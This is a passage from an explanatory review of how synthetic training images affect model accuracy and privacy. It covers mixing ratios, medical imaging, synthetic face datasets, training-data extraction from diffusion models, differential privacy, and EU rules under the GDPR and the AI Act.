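Measured rates range from about 1 to more than 100, if Hypersim's rate of about 100 is included. A team can't look up the right rate for its own task, but it can estimate one by training on a quarter, half and all of its photographs, with and without the synthetic images, and comparing the two accuracy curves.

### When more synthetic images do nothing or harm

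Synthetic images can fail to help because the photographs already cover the task, which is the most harmless kind of failure. This happened with the low-variation vehicle renders, and Burdorf and colleagues found something similar for cars. When they replaced the Synscapes renders with GAN images generated from the same layouts, a mixture with 20% photographs needed 2,780 photographs to match the original score for cars, compared with 2,727 without synthetic images.

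Synthetic images can also outweigh the real ones in training. *On Rendering Synthetic Images for Training an Object Detector* (2014) reports that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of synthetic images grew. The best ratio was 15 to 20 synthetic images per photograph for a neural network, but 50 and 100 for two older methods. Giving the photographs a fixed share of each batch should reduce this problem, because adding synthetic images then doesn't lower the weight of the real ones.

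Some reported declines in accuracy from adding more synthetic images are too small to mean much. In *Deep Learning-Based Tracking and Lineage Reconstruction of Ligament Breakup* (2026), a study of liquid breaking into droplets, adding 250 synthetic images to 250 real ones raised the F1 score from 0.770 to 0.858. With 1,000 synthetic images, the score was 0.849. The test set had only 37 images, so the fall could easily be chance, though the earlier rise is fairly convincing.

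The quality of the synthetic images matters more than any particular ratio of synthetic to real. *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) keeps the size of the training set fixed and replaces photographs with synthetic images. Replacing 30% of the photographs with Blender renders lowered the mAP@50 of two detectors by 2.8 and 1.4 points. Replacing the same share with renders restyled by a GAN lowered it by 17.0 and 19.4 points. Trained on the plain renders alone, the detectors scored only 36.5 and 23.0.

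In *CheXGenBench* (2025), adding more images from Sana, a newer generator, to real chest X-rays kept improving classification. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also helped classification up to a point, but in segmentation, adding more of them either stopped helping or lowered accuracy. *CheXGenBench* attributes the difference to segmentation's greater dependence on fine texture and sharp edges.

The kind of variation in the synthetic images also affects accuracy. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) added up to five edited copies of each aircraft photograph to the training set. Copies with new backgrounds always improved accuracy. A few copies with changes to the aircraft's colour or texture improved it slightly, but adding more reduced it. Colour and texture may help identify an aircraft's type, while the background is of little use for this. In *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic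 Data* (2025), accuracy was still rising at ten synthetic images per photograph when layouts and prompts were varied.

Tests that replace photographs within a fixed total can be misleading. In *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a classifier that looks for air bubbles in laboratory samples kept an accuracy above 99% when 75% of its 2,240 training images were synthetic. The other 560 photographs might have been enough by themselves for such an easy task. (The hybrid results for fruit raise the same doubt.)

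Replacing real images with synthetic ones can improve results if the synthetic ones more closely resemble the conditions of use. *SynGallery* (2026) renders paintings as they would appear on a gallery wall, from several angles. A network for recognising paintings scored 73.5 when trained on 12,403 of these renders and 67.2 when trained on the same number of studio photographs. But the renders were made from the same museum's catalogue photographs, so real images were still needed.

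### Medical images

Individual studies can be unrepresentative, which makes a systematic review useful. Folguera-Profitós (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging*, reviewed 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. Segmentation studies in medicine usually report the Dice coefficient, which is the same as the F1 score used earlier for parts of the face. The median changes relative to training on real images were:

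| Training images | Measure | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | Dice coefficient | −10.2% |
| Real and synthetic | Dice coefficient | +1.2% |
| Real and synthetic | Classification accuracy | +4.3% |
| Real and synthetic | Classification precision | +7.8% |
| Real and synthetic | Classification recall | +5.3% |

The review supports adding synthetic medical images to real ones, but not replacing the real ones. The size of the benefit is less certain, because only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) had a low risk of bias, and studies in which synthetic images failed to help may never have been published. The studies also differed too much, and reported their statistics too incompletely, for a meta-analysis, so the medians only describe the results that the studies reported.

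The gains were larger in classification than in segmentation, but this doesn't prove that synthetic images suit classification better, because different studies contributed to each figure and their real datasets may have differed in size. About three-quarters of the studies used GANs, so the medians may not apply to newer generators. *CheXGenBench* shows that the choice of generator can determine whether additional images help.

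### Why a few real images help so much

A few real photographs can't train a network from scratch, but they may be enough if only a small part of it needs correcting. In *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023) looked for such a part in YOLOv3, a detector with 107 layers. They trained one detector on street photographs and two on frames from Grand Theft Auto V, one of them with its backbone frozen. All the detectors started with the same backbone, pretrained on ImageNet.

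They then fed the same 200 street photographs to all three and compared the outputs of each layer, using a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the outputs of the same layer in two detectors, with one row per photograph and each column's average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is close to 1 if photographs with similar outputs in one detector also have similar outputs in the other, and close to 0 if the similarities in the two detectors are unrelated.

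CKA similarity between the detectors trained on photographs and on game frames was above 0.9 in the first 13 layers. It averaged about 0.7 over the whole backbone and 0.3 over the head, the part that turns features into boxes and classes. It was between 0.05 and 0.2 in the three layers that output the boxes. Heads normally differ somewhat even when the training images are the same, but those of the two detectors trained on game frames were much more alike, averaging about 0.63.

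Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a few photographs could change how the later layers combine simple cues. The network wouldn't have to relearn the cues themselves, which would take far more images. The suggestion fits the results, but Ljungqvist and colleagues didn't add any photographs to the synthetic training set, so they didn't test it.

Their evidence for where in the network the problem lies also has gaps. The shared backbone makes the early layers more likely to be similar. To save memory, the team shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels for the comparison, although the detectors had trained on images of 416 by 416. The comparison also included no detector trained on a second set of photographs, so the differences might be typical of detectors trained on any two datasets.

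The detectors trained on game frames scored about 12 mAP@50 on street photographs whether or not the backbone was frozen, compared with 43 for the one trained on photographs. Damage to the pretrained features therefore can't explain the low score. Either the head learned to use good features in the wrong way, or the ImageNet features were poorly suited to street scenes. Training a new head on photographs with the backbone still frozen would help to tell these apart, but the study didn't test this.

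Real photographs probably correct different errors in different tasks. For the industrial parts, adding five photographs raised mAP@50:95 by 6 to 9 points and mAP@50 by 3 to 6. The detectors may have learned to draw tighter boxes, or boxes more like the annotators', although mAP@50 also had less room to rise. For the military vehicles, Fokkinga and colleagues found the two scores close together in every test. Most of their detectors' boxes were already accurate, so the main improvement was in telling similar vehicles apart. Heslinga and colleagues suspect that their 3D models lack some of the small details that distinguish tanks, and photographs would supply these.

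## When does privacy matter for synthetic training images?

A hospital that adds synthetic scans to its own training set faces a different privacy problem from one that publishes synthetic scans because it can't publish real ones. The remark by Jordon and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that privacy matters less for labelled synthetic images relies on this difference. They make the point in one sentence, but the rest of their report supports a fuller argument:

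1. An organisation usually replaces real records with synthetic ones because the recipients may not see the real ones.
2. The synthetic records must resemble the real ones to be useful, but must not reveal anything about the people behind them.
3. These aims conflict, because records that match the originals more closely usually reveal more.
4. A developer who adds synthetic images to real ones already holds the real images, so the synthetic ones have nothing to hide from the developer.
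5. They can therefore resemble the real images as closely as is useful for training.

The conflict in step 3 is worst for unusual people. Jordon and colleagues give the example of a multi-billionaire in data about wealth. Synthetic data would either get the statistics on the very rich wrong or reveal information about this person. A scan of a very rare condition would pose a similar problem.

Many rendered images pose no privacy risk because they are made without personal data. For example, an image of a pallet rendered from a design file can't reveal anything about a person.

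### Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference is an attack that tries to find out whether a particular person's data was in the original dataset. The answer is sometimes harmless, since learning that someone was in the 2021 UK census reveals almost nothing about them. But if the data comes from a study of smokers, membership reveals that the person smokes, which an insurer might want to know.

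Differential privacy limits what such an attack can achieve. A randomised algorithm M satisfies it if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set of possible outputs S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. M might train a generator and then produce images with it. If ε and δ are small, the output hardly depends on whether the person's data was there. For this to protect a person who appears in several photographs, D and D′ must differ in all of them.

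Suppose δ is 0 and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person was in the data. With ε = 0.1, the output can raise this estimate to at most 52.5%. The limit is 73% with ε = 1. With ε = 5, it is 99.3%, which is hardly any protection.

Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, so nobody can verify it by looking at the images. A synthetic face may resemble a real person by coincidence, and the resemblance violates that person's privacy only if their presence in the training data made it more likely.

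To train a generator with differential privacy, developers usually limit how much each example can change the weights and add random noise to every update. The generator can then produce any number of images without weakening the privacy guarantee. But the noise makes the images less accurate, especially for rare cases. Jordon and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that no efficient algorithm can satisfy differential privacy and preserve the correlations between pairs of features for every possible dataset, although it may be possible for a particular one.

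Adding noise to rendered images of pallets would protect nobody, because the renderer's output doesn't depend on anyone's data. The two probabilities in the formula are therefore equal, and differential privacy already holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

Noise is also of little use if a developer trains a generator on its own photographs and keeps the generated images to itself, because the developer already has the photographs. Outsiders may get the finished network, but that network also learned from the photographs directly, and noise in the synthetic images can't hide what it learned from them. The noise would tend to remove rare cases, which are among the most useful things that synthetic images can add. Jordon and colleagues likewise recommend working on the privacy of trained models instead of generating private data to train them.

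### Real images in the training set

The argument applies only to the synthetic images. The real ones may show identifiable people, such as pedestrians in street scenes. If they do, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a developer to have a legal basis for using those images, such as consent or a legitimate interest.

Mixing real and synthetic images can extend GDPR duties to the synthetic ones. The European Data Protection Board's GDPR guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), treats a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data as personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately. On this reading, pooling 50 photographs of pedestrians with 10,000 renders brings the whole pool under the GDPR. Storing the renders separately would keep them outside the GDPR until training.

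The trained network can leak information too, because networks partly memorise their training images. An attacker who has someone's photograph can run the network on it, and an unusually confident output suggests that the photograph was used in training. Some ways of mixing images may increase this risk. Heslinga and colleagues repeated each photograph hundreds of times, which is harmless with pictures of military vehicles but could make memorisation more likely with patients' scans. Training the network itself with differential privacy would limit the leak but make the network somewhat less accurate.

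### Generators and scans of people

Step 4 of the argument assumes that the developer already holds the real images used to train the generator. That is true if the generator was trained on the developer's own photographs, but a public text-to-image model was trained on other people's. If the model reproduces one of those photographs, the developer receives personal data it didn't have before.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) showed that training images can be recovered from large pretrained models. Generated copies are rarely identical pixel by pixel, so the paper counts a training image as extracted if a generated image lies within a set distance of it. It also counts how many training images, k, lie within that distance of the extracted one. k might be large for a logo that appears on thousands of web pages, which a model can be expected to learn. A small k is more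 worrying, because the model has then memorised something that occurs only once or a few times, such as a photograph of a private individual.

The problem persists in recent models. According to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), a memorised prompt steers the model towards the training image it was paired with. Captions copied from the generator's training data are therefore probably riskier than prompts a team writes itself. Most teams start from a pretrained model and can't change how its developers trained it, so the paper proposes a safeguard that works during generation.

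Such a safeguard doesn't help if a team shares the model itself, because an attacker with the full weights can bypass any safeguard that works during generation. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a way to recover training images from fine-tuned models posted online. Protecting the model during training usually involves selecting the training data carefully, which is impractical with only a few images. A hospital that adapts a generator to a few patients' scans may therefore take a greater risk by sharing the generator than by sharing a checked selection of the images it generates.

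Rendered images can also derive from real people. Wood and colleagues built their 3D face model from scans of 511 people, and a render that closely matched one of them could identify that person. Randomly combining face shape, skin and hair should make a close match less likely. Asking 511 people for consent is also feasible, unlike asking everyone who appears in hundreds of thousands of photographs from the web.

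### Synthetic faces as a replacement

Face recognition is the clearest case in which synthetic images replace real ones. To learn to tell whether two images show the same person, a network needs many pictures of each of thousands of people. Researchers used to collect these from the web without consent, but they have since withdrawn several of the resulting datasets, including VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M.

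Face-recognition networks trained on synthetic images can now match the accuracy of those trained on some real datasets. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports 95.67% accuracy for the synthetic set VariFace and 94.91% for VIGFace, compared with 94.70% for CASIA-WebFace, a real dataset. But CASIA-WebFace is small by current standards. It has 494,000 images, while WebFace4M has 4.2 million.

Most synthetic face sets come from generators trained on real faces, so the privacy problem may remain. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared every image in six synthetic sets with every image in the generator's training data, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each set. All six sets contained synthetic faces that several observers agreed showed a person from the training data. One of the sets was DCFace, whose creators had already removed images too similar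 to real ones.

The study shows that leaks occur but not how common they are. A face recogniser classified almost all the retrieved pairs as the same person, but the researchers warn against relying on this result. Some pairs showed young children, whom recognisers often confuse, and some synthetic images contained no face.

In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) found that automatic matching produces many false alarms. They set recognisers to confuse two different people in only 0.1% of comparisons. Even so, all or nearly all images in each of nine synthetic sets matched someone in WebFace4M, including sets whose creators had never used it. This is partly because comparing one face with 4.2 million photographs at that error rate produces about 4,200 chance matches. The results also depend on the recogniser. With one recogniser, 0.3% of images in the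 HyperFace set matched someone in CelebA, another real dataset, while with another, 97.4% did.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore developed a score that allows for the natural resemblance between strangers. For each synthetic image, they find the most similar real photograph. For each real photograph, they find the most similar photograph of a different person. They average the similarities over five recognisers and calculate

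SO = 100 × ∫ f(x) F(x) dx

where f(x) is the distribution of similarities for the synthetic images and F(x) is the share of real photographs with a similarity below x. Suppose that four real photographs have similarities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and two synthetic images have 0.45 and 0.55. The synthetic images exceed 50% and 75% of the real ones, so the score is 62.5. A score above 50 means that synthetic faces tend to be closer to real people than real strangers are to each other.

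The researchers also calculated the score for identities, using the average features of all images of each person. The table compares each synthetic set with the real dataset that gave the highest identity score, among those its creators had used:

| Synthetic set | Real dataset | Score for images | Score for identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 29.7 | 68.5 |
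| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| DCFace | WebFace4M | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | 21.3 | 38.8 |
| SynFace | FFHQ | 18.9 | 33.3 |
| SynMulti-PIE | FFHQ | 13.3 | 22.0 |
| Digi2Real | WebFace4M | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| HyperFace | FFHQ | 10.4 | 15.5 |

Three of the nine sets scored above 50 for identities. In CemiFace, 5 of the 55 images of each artificial person were copies of a real photograph. Without these copies, its image score fell to 49, but its identity score fell only to 89. So the generated images were no closer to individual photographs than strangers' photographs are to each other, yet each artificial person as a whole still resembled a real one. Borsukiewicz and colleagues blame the generator's conditioning, the input that determines whose face it generates, more than its training.

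A score below 50 doesn't prove that a set is safe, because the score is an average. If 6,400 of HyperFace's 640,000 images (1%) were exact copies of photographs in FFHQ, its score for images would rise only from 10.4 to about 11.3. This may be why Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found recognisable people in DCFace even though that set scores below 50. VariFace and VIGFace, the two sets with the best accuracy, were not among the nine.

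### Hospitals and other recipients

If a hospital sends synthetic scans to outside researchers in place of real ones, the scans have to protect its patients' privacy. Membership inference would be a serious threat if all the original patients had the same disease, since learning that someone was among them would reveal their diagnosis. Adding noise could protect patients, but it would probably increase the loss of accuracy that medical studies already report for training without real scans. The leakage figures for faces don't apply to scans, so a hospital would need to test its own generator.

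The risk also depends on who receives the images. In an example from the EDPB, a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute could realistically identify the patients, not on whether the hospital could. But if the institute works on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's ability to identify them is what counts. A hospital that publishes synthetic scans has to consider anyone who might download them, including people who know a patient.

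### EU law

The GDPR has no general exemption for synthetic data. Data is anonymous, and therefore outside the law, only if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant for every person in it. The EDPB proposes three tests:

- No combination of details is unique to one person.
- Nobody can link the data to other data about the same person.
- Nobody can use the data to infer something specific and meaningful about a person.

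Data that passes all three tests is anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis. The EDPB warns that querying synthetic data or an AI model can reveal information about an individual. One way to check is to generate the data again without that person's record and see whether the same information can still be inferred. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

Turning personal images into anonymous ones also requires a legal basis, because it involves processing the originals. A company can't avoid the GDPR by training a generator on people's photographs and then deleting them. The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation are a draft, which was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

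The EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data in its rules on sensitive personal data, such as health data or ethnic origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved these rules from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended them beyond the providers of high-risk systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

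Article 4a allows developers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Developers must also restrict access to the data, not pass it on, delete it afterwards and record why they needed it. The GDPR still applies.

This means that a developer who wants to check a face recogniser for ethnic bias must first consider whether synthetic faces would be enough. It doesn't oblige developers to train on synthetic images, and it doesn't make synthetic images anonymous. A developer could reasonably argue that synthetic faces aren't enough for this check, since accuracy on synthetic images is a poor guide to accuracy on real ones.

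The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires providers of AI image generators to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The mark identifies an image as synthetic but does not show whether it resembles a real person.

### Deciding a particular case

How much privacy matters depends largely on what the generator learned from, who receives the images, and whether real images remain in use. A developer who still uses real images has to protect them. Without them, the network can learn about real people only from the synthetic images, which makes it harder to achieve both accuracy and privacy.

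| Case | Generator learned from | Recipients of the images | Real images still in use? | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered pallets added to warehouse photographs | No personal data | The developer | Yes | Workers visible in the photographs |
| Pictures of people from a public text-to-image model | Strangers' photographs | The developer | Depends on the project | Memorised photographs |
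| Generated scans added to a hospital's own | The hospital's patients | The hospital | Yes | Leaks from the trained network, if the hospital shares it |
| Generated scans published in place of real ones | The hospital's patients | Anyone | Not by the recipients | Identifying patients or revealing a diagnosis |
| Published synthetic faces for training recognisers | Photographs from the web | Anyone | Usually not | Artificial people who closely resemble real ones |
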